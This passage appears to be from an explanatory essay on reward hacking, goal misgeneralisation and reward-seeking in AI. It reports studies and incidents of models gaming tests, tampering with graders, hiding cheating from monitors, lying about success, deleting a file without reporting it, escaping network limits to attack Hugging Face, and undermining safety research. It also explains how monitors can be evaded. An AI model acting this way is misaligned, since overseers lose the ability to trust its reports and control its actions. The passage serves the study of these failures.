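R is the improvement since the start of training, and d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. d is the square root of the average of ln(p/p₀) over the trained model's answers, with p and p₀ as in the drift penalty described earlier. α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors offset this improvement.

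The curve peaks where d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height there is βd. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at d = e, or about 2.72:

| Distance d | True improvement R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

By a distance of 7.39, the model has lost everything it gained, and further training makes it worse than it was at the start. A more accurate reward model delays this. With β at 0.4, the peak moves to a distance of 4.48 and rises to 1.79, but the curve still turns down afterwards.

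The score used in training keeps rising, so the developer can't use it to find the peak. They need a separate measure, such as fresh human judgements at regular intervals. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons helped, while the drift penalty achieved no more than stopping early would have. No people took part in these experiments, so the formula strictly describes a disagreement between two reward models, but the medical rubric experiment by Yang and colleagues followed the same pattern.

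### How goblins got into ChatGPT

A reward can also be slightly wrong in a way that nobody thinks to measure. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in late 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. Gremlins, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a selectable "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

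OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward for playful, nerdy language, and the model learned to use the words "goblin" and "gremlin" as an easy way to seem playful. When OpenAI's researchers compared answers to the same task, the reward was higher for answers with either word than for answers without in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions. Creature words increased there by nearly the same proportion, although the reward had applied only to answers written with those instructions. OpenAI also reused some of the model's answers as examples for later training, which made the words even more common. In March 2026, it retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI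 had to instruct its coding agent, Codex, not to mention them.

Mentions of goblins do little harm and are unusually easy to count. If the reward had slightly favoured answers that sounded confident, the same process could have spread overconfidence through several models, and users would have found it much harder to notice.

### How often models cheat

The goblins could exploit their reward without intending to deceive anyone. More recent reward hacking often looks deliberate, because language models can write in their reasoning that they are about to fool a test. For example, an agent asked to fix a program may instead write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

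Telling a model not to do this doesn't reliably work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, tried several prompts in 2025 on a task that asked for faster training code. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to keep to the intended methods | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
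| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A claim that the code will help Alzheimer's researchers, with a request to avoid shortcuts | 70% |

The high rate in every row is more informative than the differences between the prompts, which may be due to chance. If METR made 20 attempts with each prompt, for example, rates of 80% and 70% would be only two attempts apart.

A larger study found that stricter instructions reduce cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even so, eight models still passed tasks by cheating,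 and four cheated more than before. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure, so a developer monitoring only web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on similar tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

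Cybersecurity tasks invite rule-breaking more than most, since their purpose is to get into systems. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, uses more ordinary work. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The test counts this as cheating, along with tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected. The rates for some of the models, including figures from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, are:

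| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. For example, the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be due to chance, and all the models faced the same scenarios.

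A model that rarely cheats on a test may cheat more often in normal use. In November 2026, testers found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when they told it that it was being measured. A model that recognises a test without being told could also cheat less, and its score would then understate how often it cheats elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops models from learning them in advance, but a model may still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as a test.

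Records of real use avoid this problem, although researchers don't control the tasks. Rogero cites a study by the research organisation Transluce, which searched coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both were common, and in nearly 2% of sessions the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences.

### Do abler models cheat more?

A more capable model can solve more tasks honestly, so it has less need to cheat, but it can also find more ways to cheat. The studies that Rogero collects differ on which effect is stronger. The company behind the coding tool Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same pattern, with Claude models as the exception, while *SpecBench* found that more capable models cheated less. In METR's tests of software tasks in June 2026,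 GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way.

Gray Swan's figures also show some newer models cheating less than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5, and all the Gemini 4 models cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. These changes may have more to do with how a company trains its models than with how capable they are. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which rule-breaking depended mainly on the model, not on the situation.

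The difficulty of the task also matters. In one benchmark that Rogero describes, models that behave well on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions. This could explain some of the disagreement, because the strongest models have much more to gain from cheating on a test at the limit of their abilities than on one they can pass easily.

There is better evidence that cheating has become more sophisticated. The boat found its lagoon by trial and error during training. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes identified the benchmark it was taking, then searched online for the answer key. It recovered answers in two runs and failed in sixteen others.

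### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents cheating on OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had nothing to do with the tests. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, point out that many of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by a route that was not permitted. They kept attacking because a public description of the test led them to expect a check on how they had found the answers, and they wanted to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. The agents' belief in oversight changed their behaviour mostly by giving them a reason to hide how they had found the answers.

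Training may have encouraged this. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal systems for more than two months before the company noticed. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models found another way to exploit the same system. If the exploits helped the models score well, as Rogero argues, training was rewarding them for working together to break the rules.

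### When breaking a rule pays

It may seem strange that a model can explain a safety rule perfectly well and then ignore it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that this is what the usual training should be expected to produce. An agent earns reward for completing its mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Breaking the rule then pays whenever

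gain from breaking the rule > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose a coding agent gets 1 point if its program passes the tests. Honest work succeeds 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 points on average. Tampering with the tests always earns the point, but a monitor catches it 20% of the time and deducts 2 points, an average penalty of 0.4. Tampering therefore earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 points on average, so training favours it over honest work.

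A monitor that catches 40% of the tampering would double the expected penalty to 0.8, and honest work would then have the higher expected reward. But if the agent gets a harder program, which it can fix honestly only 10% of the time, the gain from tampering rises to 0.9, which again exceeds the expected penalty. This fits the finding that models which behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder ones.

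The agent can learn to tamper without doing this calculation. Training makes whatever earned more reward more likely, so the agent only has to try tampering now and then. With practice, it may also get better at hiding the tampering. If the monitor's detection rate falls from 40% to 10%, the expected penalty drops to 0.2, and tampering raises the expected reward on both programs. In that case, more training has made the agent less safe, whereas Baum thinks it should make the agent safer.

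In Baum's view, this kind of training also changes what a rule means to the agent. The rule "don't edit the tests" is evidence that the developer wants a working program. An agent that learns only from rewards and penalties has no reason to interpret it that way, and can treat the rule as another obstacle to the reward.

The same pressure can distort an agent's reasoning even if nobody grades it. For example, an agent might sometimes write that the tests are probably out of date and then edit them. If those attempts earn more reward on average, training makes both the excuse and the edit more likely. Baum calls this *motivated reasoning*.

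The argument shows which behaviour training favours, but it isn't enough to predict how often a particular model will cheat. That also depends on the model's habits before this training, because an agent that never tries tampering can't learn that tampering earns more reward. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% suggests that developers can keep familiar kinds of cheating rare. The rate is less reassuring about cheating that the monitors miss, because developers can't penalise or count what they don't detect.

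### Checks that are harder to fool

The obvious response is to catch more cheating, but it matters which kind is caught. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) analyses an agent that can cheat openly or put extra effort into hiding its cheating. Suppose a task is worth 1 point, and effort reduces the agent's payoff by 0.3 for honest work, 0.05 for cheating and another 0.1 for hiding the cheating. A monitor detects 90% of open cheating but only 20% of hidden cheating, and the agent loses its point if it is caught.

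| What the agent does | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats openly | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cheats and hides it | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Works honestly on a task it can solve | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Admits that a task is impossible | 0 | 0 |

Open cheating earns the agent the most reward when there is no monitor. Adding the monitor makes honest work the best strategy on tasks the agent can solve, which is an improvement, but on impossible tasks the agent switches from open to hidden cheating. The developers would see cheating almost disappear from their records, although the agent would still be cheating on every impossible task.

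Hidden cheating on those tasks would stop increasing the learner's expected reward only if the monitor caught 85% of it. Adding monitors helps less if they all miss the same cheating. Three independent monitors that each catch 20% would together catch about 49% (1 − 0.8³). But if half of all hidden cheating is invisible to every monitor, and each still catches 20% overall, three of them catch about 39%, and no number of them can catch more than 50%.

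Developers can also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which may openly describe a hack. This helps them find problems, but including the monitor's verdict in the reward is risky. Rogero cites research in which models trained that way learned to disguise their reasoning and kept hacking.

### Larger penalties

If detection can't improve much, the developer could raise the penalty instead. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a large enough penalty can deter crime even if inspections are rare. A person can't pay a fine larger than everything they own, but Gans and Holden point out that an AI developer writes the agent's reward, so it can make the penalty as large as it likes. In the tampering example, a penalty of 100 points would outweigh the gain of 0.6 even if the developer audited only one run in a hundred.

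This works only if the agent can't learn in advance which runs will be audited, and if the evidence survives. An agent that can erase the evidence 99 times out of 100 cuts the expected penalty from 1 point to 0.01. Gans and Holden conclude that when evidence can disappear, developers have to make concealment harder or reduce what the agent gains by breaking the rule.

There is also a technical obstacle, because common training methods don't use the size of the penalty as Becker's argument requires. *TAP* (2026) examined agents that should check before taking a risky action. The agents trained with group relative policy optimisation, which standardises the rewards within each group of attempts. For example, an agent might skip the check in eight attempts, of which seven go well and earn 1 point each, and one causes a violation and loses 1 point.

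- With a penalty of 1, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.66. Each success scores 0.38 and the violation scores −2.65.
- With a penalty of 8, the average is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 2.98. Each success still scores 0.38 and the violation still scores −2.65.

The larger penalty changes nothing, because it widens the spread of rewards by the same factor. When all eight attempts go well, the penalty doesn't enter the calculation, and any reward for speed teaches the agent to skip the check. In *TAP*'s experiments, most risky episodes still ended in a violation when the negative rewards were multiplied by 4 or 8, and the agent rarely checked first. *TAP* proposes giving extra weight to the worst outcomes instead of relying on the average.

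### Removing the reward for cheating

A developer can avoid the contest between agent and monitor by repairing the task so that cheating earns no reward. If the real tests run on a separate computer that the agent can't reach, tampering with its own copy doesn't raise its reward, whether or not anyone notices. In the example with hidden cheating, the value of cheating falls from 0.65 to −0.15, because the agent still loses 0.15 by making the attempt.

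Rogero finds general agreement that making tasks harder to exploit reduces reward hacking. But developers can repair only the weaknesses they know about. When the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, its agents tried to get round the block with other commands. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's repairs worked for a few days.

Developers can also make honesty more rewarding, for example by giving some credit to an agent that stops and reports an impossible task. In the example from *Fixed or just hidden?*, the credit would have to exceed 0.65 to beat hidden cheating. With that much credit, an agent would do better to report a solvable task as impossible if the task takes 0.4 in effort, because honest work then yields only 0.6. Someone would have to check the reports, though checking whether a task is possible is often easier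 than uncovering a well-hidden cheat. The credit also can't replace monitoring, because open cheating without a monitor yields 0.95.

Other methods try to limit what a model learns when it cheats, because learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the task is allowed. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes another method. When a monitor flags cheating, the developers leave it unpenalised but let training on that attempt change only a designated set of the model's parameters, which they delete afterwards. In experiments, deleting these parameters could also remove hacks the monitor had missed, presumably because those hacks had come to depend on the same parameters as the detected ones. The models still learned the intended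 task. Hu and colleagues have so far tested the method only with small models and simple monitors. If a model cheats in many unrelated ways, those ways of cheating might not all depend on the deleted parameters.

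## Whether the system learns the intended goal

Even when a reward is correct, a system may learn a different goal that earned the same reward in training. For example, the parcel robot could have learned to go to green doors. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. It is easy to miss because a system with the wrong goal behaves as its developers intended until its situation changes.

### The agent that ran past the coin

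The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a wide variety of computer-generated levels. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the intended goal. But in every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

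Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

The number of coins the agent collects is a misleading measure of whether it has learned to seek them. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, compared a trained agent with a script that only moves right and sometimes jumps. The script got the coin 55.5% of the time by running into it. The trained agent got it about 59% of the time, 3.63 percentage points more often, and the difference may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59% figure could have concluded that the agent was looking for the coin and needed more practice.

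The agent might also have learned to run to the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, which fits "go right" rather than "go to the wall". Yet the part of the system that estimates values rated positions beside the wall highest, and the coin had no noticeable effect on its estimates. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates values had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained together on a correct reward.

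Sometimes only the designer can say which goal is wrong. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards were consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so choosing the gem was a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

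### When a failure counts as a wrong goal

Many systems fail in new situations because they can no longer cope, while others remain competent but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both failures with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, doing worse than if it had stood still.

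Only the second failure is goal misgeneralisation, which Shah and colleagues define as a case where the agent is still capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits some other goal. The agent doesn't need to have a desire, or any internal representation of a goal, to meet their definition.

The coin agent earns a low reward once the coin moves, unlike the boat that circled for points, which kept scoring well. A developer who kept calculating the correct reward after release would therefore notice the coin agent's problem. But most systems stop receiving rewards when training ends, often because calculating them takes human effort or information that is available only during training.

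Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are easier to learn than the real goal or that bring reward more often. In one of their mazes, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

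In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive which goal carries over. Designers could use this to guess what an agent might mistake for its goal, although what is salient to a neural network may not be salient to them.

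The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of sums with two unknown quantities, in which the computer asked for each unknown and then answered. When they gave it "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask about whatever is unknown" and "always ask something first" equally well.

### Can reward itself become the goal?

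The researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever in a network led to a rewarded action, and that the common description of it as a way to build an agent that wants reward is mistaken. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training might strengthen a tendency to grab rubbish when some is nearby. The resulting robot grabs rubbish, but it needn't represent points at all, and it has no particular reason to press a button that gives out free points if it never pressed one during training.

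The experiments with small agents support this. The coin agent ran past the coin, the only thing that had earned it a reward. The agent that visited spheres kept following its partner as penalties accumulated, even though it could observe its own past reward.

But Turner's argument shows only that reward need not become the goal. A game-playing agent has no way to represent the people who score it, whereas a language model has read about reinforcement learning, unit tests and graders, and can work out that it may be in training. Such a model could learn the goal "do whatever the grader will reward", which fits the training rewards perfectly. A model that acts on this goal is called a *reward-seeker*.

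*Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and leads to good scores without unnecessary reasoning. The same is true of several related goals, which Redwood Research groups together as "fitness-seeking", meaning motivations centred on doing well in training and tests. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that the misbehaviour of current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly looks like fitness-seeking.

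Some models write down that they are trying to please a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

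Such reasoning is suggestive but a poor measure, because a model can act on what it expects a grader to reward without mentioning the grader, or mention the grader and then do something else. Researchers need to know whether the model would have acted differently if it had expected a different reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published a way to find out. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, change what a model believes about its grader and measure how its behaviour changes. They use harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to build a list in Python with a one-line expression, called a comprehension, or with a loop. The method works as follows:

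1. Describe a fictional world in which the grader rewards comprehensions but users prefer loops, and another in which these preferences are reversed.
2. Have a language model turn each description into thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
3. Train one copy of the model on the documents from each world.
4. Give both copies ordinary programming tasks, and count how often each one uses comprehensions.

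The documents describe what the grader and the users like, but never how AI models behave, so the model can't copy the behaviour. The researchers don't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise that as a test. In one trial, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code in the users' style.

The documents need to give the grader and users opposing preferences. Højmark and colleagues first tried documents about a single party, and the models applied that party's preference to everyone else. A model that learned only that the grader likes comprehensions might use them because it inferred that users like them too. Stating in the documents that users prefer loops rules out this explanation.

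The measure is the *grader gap*:

rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't − rate when users want them and the grader doesn't

A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always followed users would have a gap of −100, and one that ignored both would have a gap of 0. The researchers repeated the comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of the users, and with an invented European law that they expected to have little influence on the models.

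To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. They attributed this to weak training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

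### What happened to o3 during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed only to improve its abilities. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whichever party opposed it. When the documents set two other parties against each other, how strongly the model sided with one over the other changed comparatively little. The model had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just better at absorbing documents. The increase was large on some tasks but small or uncertain on others.

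The researchers also tested honesty, because a preference for one style of code over another does no harm. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership demands finishing the task at all costs.

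| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Without any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition. It became far more honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents stated that the company's leaders wanted the task finished. In a second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

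These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The method also doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. The large gap on promises comes from documents that described situations much like the test. The results on coding style are useful here because they show a similar trend with documents that had no moral content.

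The trend may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. It did not find the effect. Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so it isn't clear which difference matters, but the result is a reason not to assume that this kind of training always produces reward-seeking.

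### From cheating to other misconduct

A model that cheats on tests isn't necessarily a reward-seeker. It may only have picked up a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped. Højmark and colleagues therefore examined two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks, and compared them with the originals. These are the average grader gaps for comprehensions:

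| Model | Before training to cheat | After training to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Neither model had been trained to favour or avoid comprehensions, which are unrelated to cheating, but learning to cheat made gpt-oss-120b follow the grader on them. Kimi changed much less, which is consistent with Redwood's impression that it had learned cheating less thoroughly.

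Learning to cheat can also lead to more serious misconduct. In a November 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on tasks from the company's own training that they knew a model could cheat on. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that the training had not directly rewarded. In other kinds of tests, it cooperated with people who had harmful aims and concealed its own aims. In 12% of attempts, it tried to undermine safety research that it was supposed to help with.

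One explanation is that a model learns something about its own character from what it does. In human writing, people who knowingly break rules in one setting tend to break them in others, and a language model has learned such patterns from billions of pages. Højmark and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task well. Both could contribute, but the first better explains misconduct that earns no reward, and the second better explains the change in gpt-oss-120b's programming style.

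The researchers made cheating easy in all of these experiments. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also did this by putting models into four games with built-in loopholes, which the models often learned to exploit without being told to. The experiments show what can happen when training rewards cheating, but they don't measure how often ordinary training has the same effect. That depends partly on how many exploitable tasks developers leave in, and OpenAI's experience with its own internal systems suggests that some usually remain.

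### Which tendencies training strengthens

Until recently, researchers argued about such effects mostly in words. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

One thing such a theory has to explain is why training changes traits that the reward ignores. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* considers two ways of doing a task that earn the same reward, and shows that training can exaggerate whichever the model favoured at the start. Suppose a model uses method A in 20% of attempts, uses method B in 10% and fails in the other 70%. Both methods earn 1 point, so the average reward is 0.3. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the score that determines how likely a method is rises in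 proportion to

probability of the method × (its reward − average reward)

This is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for A and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for B. Method A gains twice as much only because the model tried it twice as often, and its lead grows with every round.

The framework of van der Weij and colleagues also predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion earlier with a simpler model.

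Invented figures can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose a model can succeed at a task either through a habit that works only in that task's environment or by working out what the grader rewards, which works everywhere. The habit starts with a weight of 0.1 and reward-seeking with 0.001. Each round of training multiplies the weight of anything that works in that round's environment by 1.1. To keep the arithmetic short, this leaves out the advantage for common methods. The developers can run 100 rounds.

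| | 100 rounds in one environment | 10 rounds in each of ten environments |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the local habit | 0.1 × 1.1¹⁰⁰ = 1,378 | 0.1 × 1.1¹⁰ = 0.26 |
| Weight of reward-seeking | 0.001 × 1.1¹⁰⁰ = 13.8 | 0.001 × 1.1¹⁰⁰ = 13.8 |

With one environment, the habit stays 100 times as strong as reward-seeking. With ten, each environment needs its own habit, which gets only ten rounds of practice, while reward-seeking gets all 100 and ends up about 53 times as strong as each habit. In *Physics of RL*, greater variety could also make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. Each tenfold drop in that probability required multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

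Varied training can also produce a model that aims to do what its developers intend. This goal works in every environment with a good grader, so it gains as much from variety as reward-seeking does. Which goal the model learns depends on which is more common at the start and on the tasks where the two earn different rewards. Whenever a flawed grader accepts a cheat, training favours reward-seeking over following the developers' intentions.

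### Adding variety to training

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. Those few levels were enough to make going right a worse strategy than getting the coin.

Teaching the intended goal sometimes takes larger changes to training. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner, researchers varied the cheese's position within a larger and larger area around the corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. After training on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present, it kept collecting shields in longer games when no monsters were left. Training on 100-step games fixed this, because the agent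 then spent time without monsters.

In these cases the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate, so they could build situations in which only the right one earned a reward. Developers can't do this with reward-seeking as long as the same grader assigns the rewards, because doing what the grader rewards by definition earns the full reward in any task they add. A more accurate grader stops a reward-seeking system from scoring higher than one that pursues the intended goal, but doesn't make it score lower.

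More varied safety training can still improve behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that after ordinary safety training on chats, their cheating model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Training on a wider range of situations reduced the misconduct. OpenAI tested reinforcement learning on realistic situations that call for qualities such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and reported improvements on most of over 50 separate tests.

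OpenAI didn't publish the training data, so Samyani and Jozdien made their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026) and tried to repeat the result. They succeeded with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, which improved on subjects it hadn't trained on and on general alignment tests, and better resisted instructions to play a harmful character. Two newer models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their data wasn't good enough for these models, or that the models had less room to improve.

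Neither study shows whether the models learned to be truthful or learned that graders reward truthfulness, since either would improve their test results. As with the lessons about the reasons behind rules, success in unfamiliar situations is better evidence than success in familiar ones, provided the model doesn't recognise the unfamiliar situation as a test. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against scheming carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

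### Permission to cheat

*Inoculation prompting* gives a model permission to exploit its training tasks. The developers might explain that exploits help them find weaknesses in the tasks. The model still learns to cheat, but because it is following an instruction when it does so, it has less reason to learn that it is the kind of system that disobeys.

The method relies on rewards depending on what a model did, regardless of why. Suppose that when a model cheats, it openly defies its instructions 90% of the time and believes cheating is acceptable 10% of the time. Both earn the same reward, so training strengthens both motives, but it strengthens the more common one more. Permitting the model to cheat changes the starting proportions, perhaps to 10% and 90%, so training then strengthens the harmless motive more. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes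 the general point that a reward can only evaluate the motives a model tries out in training.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when a short addition to the prompt gave their model permission to cheat, it still cheated on nearly every task it could exploit, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%. The method didn't require the developers to detect any cheating.

However, the resulting model is an expert at cheating, and its developers must trust it not to cheat without permission. They also need to know roughly where cheating is possible, because telling a model that it may cheat on every task would encourage it to look for cheats it might otherwise never have tried. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation as a partial remedy and cite a 2026 study in which it still led to unwanted behaviour in new situations.

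Inoculation gives a model permission to exploit the grader, but it may not reduce reward-seeking much, because the model still gets more reward by working out what the grader checks. It could make reward-seeking less hostile without making it weaker, and measuring the grader gap would be a good way to test this.

### Why ordinary tests can miss a wrong goal

A test with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed the coin agent's problem, so someone had to think of moving the coin. With a more complicated task, the designers may not know what the agent could have confused with the goal, and they can't vary everything.

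Reward-seeking is harder to detect, because the test itself is a kind of grader. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is a reward-seeker. It takes a test of honesty that both a reward-seeker and an honest model would pass 98% of the time. After it passes, the chance that it is a reward-seeker is

0.3 × 0.98 / (0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.98) = 30%

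The model did well on a difficult test, but the developer has learned nothing about its goal. Suppose the developer then uses a contrastive test, in which 85% of reward-seekers and 15% of other models side with the grader. If the model sides with the grader, the chance that it is a reward-seeker rises from 30% to 0.3 × 0.85 / (0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.15), or about 71%.

Even tests designed to find reward-seekers can fail if the model works out what they are testing. Højmark and colleagues quote the reasoning of a model that noticed a conflict between a grader and users. It concluded that it should side with the users because the graders would reward that, so it gave the same answer as an honest model.

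Training a system against the faults a test reveals can make matters worse. If a reward-seeker breaks promises and the developers penalise it, it may learn only that this grader checks for broken promises. It will then pass the test, and the developers will lose their evidence that something was wrong.

Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic did this and found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training attempts, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. Awareness alone doesn't show that a model is obeying the grader, since an honest model may also notice that someone is checking its work. But when Anthropic's researchers altered Fable 5's internal representation of the grader,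 the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, which suggests that the awareness was affecting what it did.

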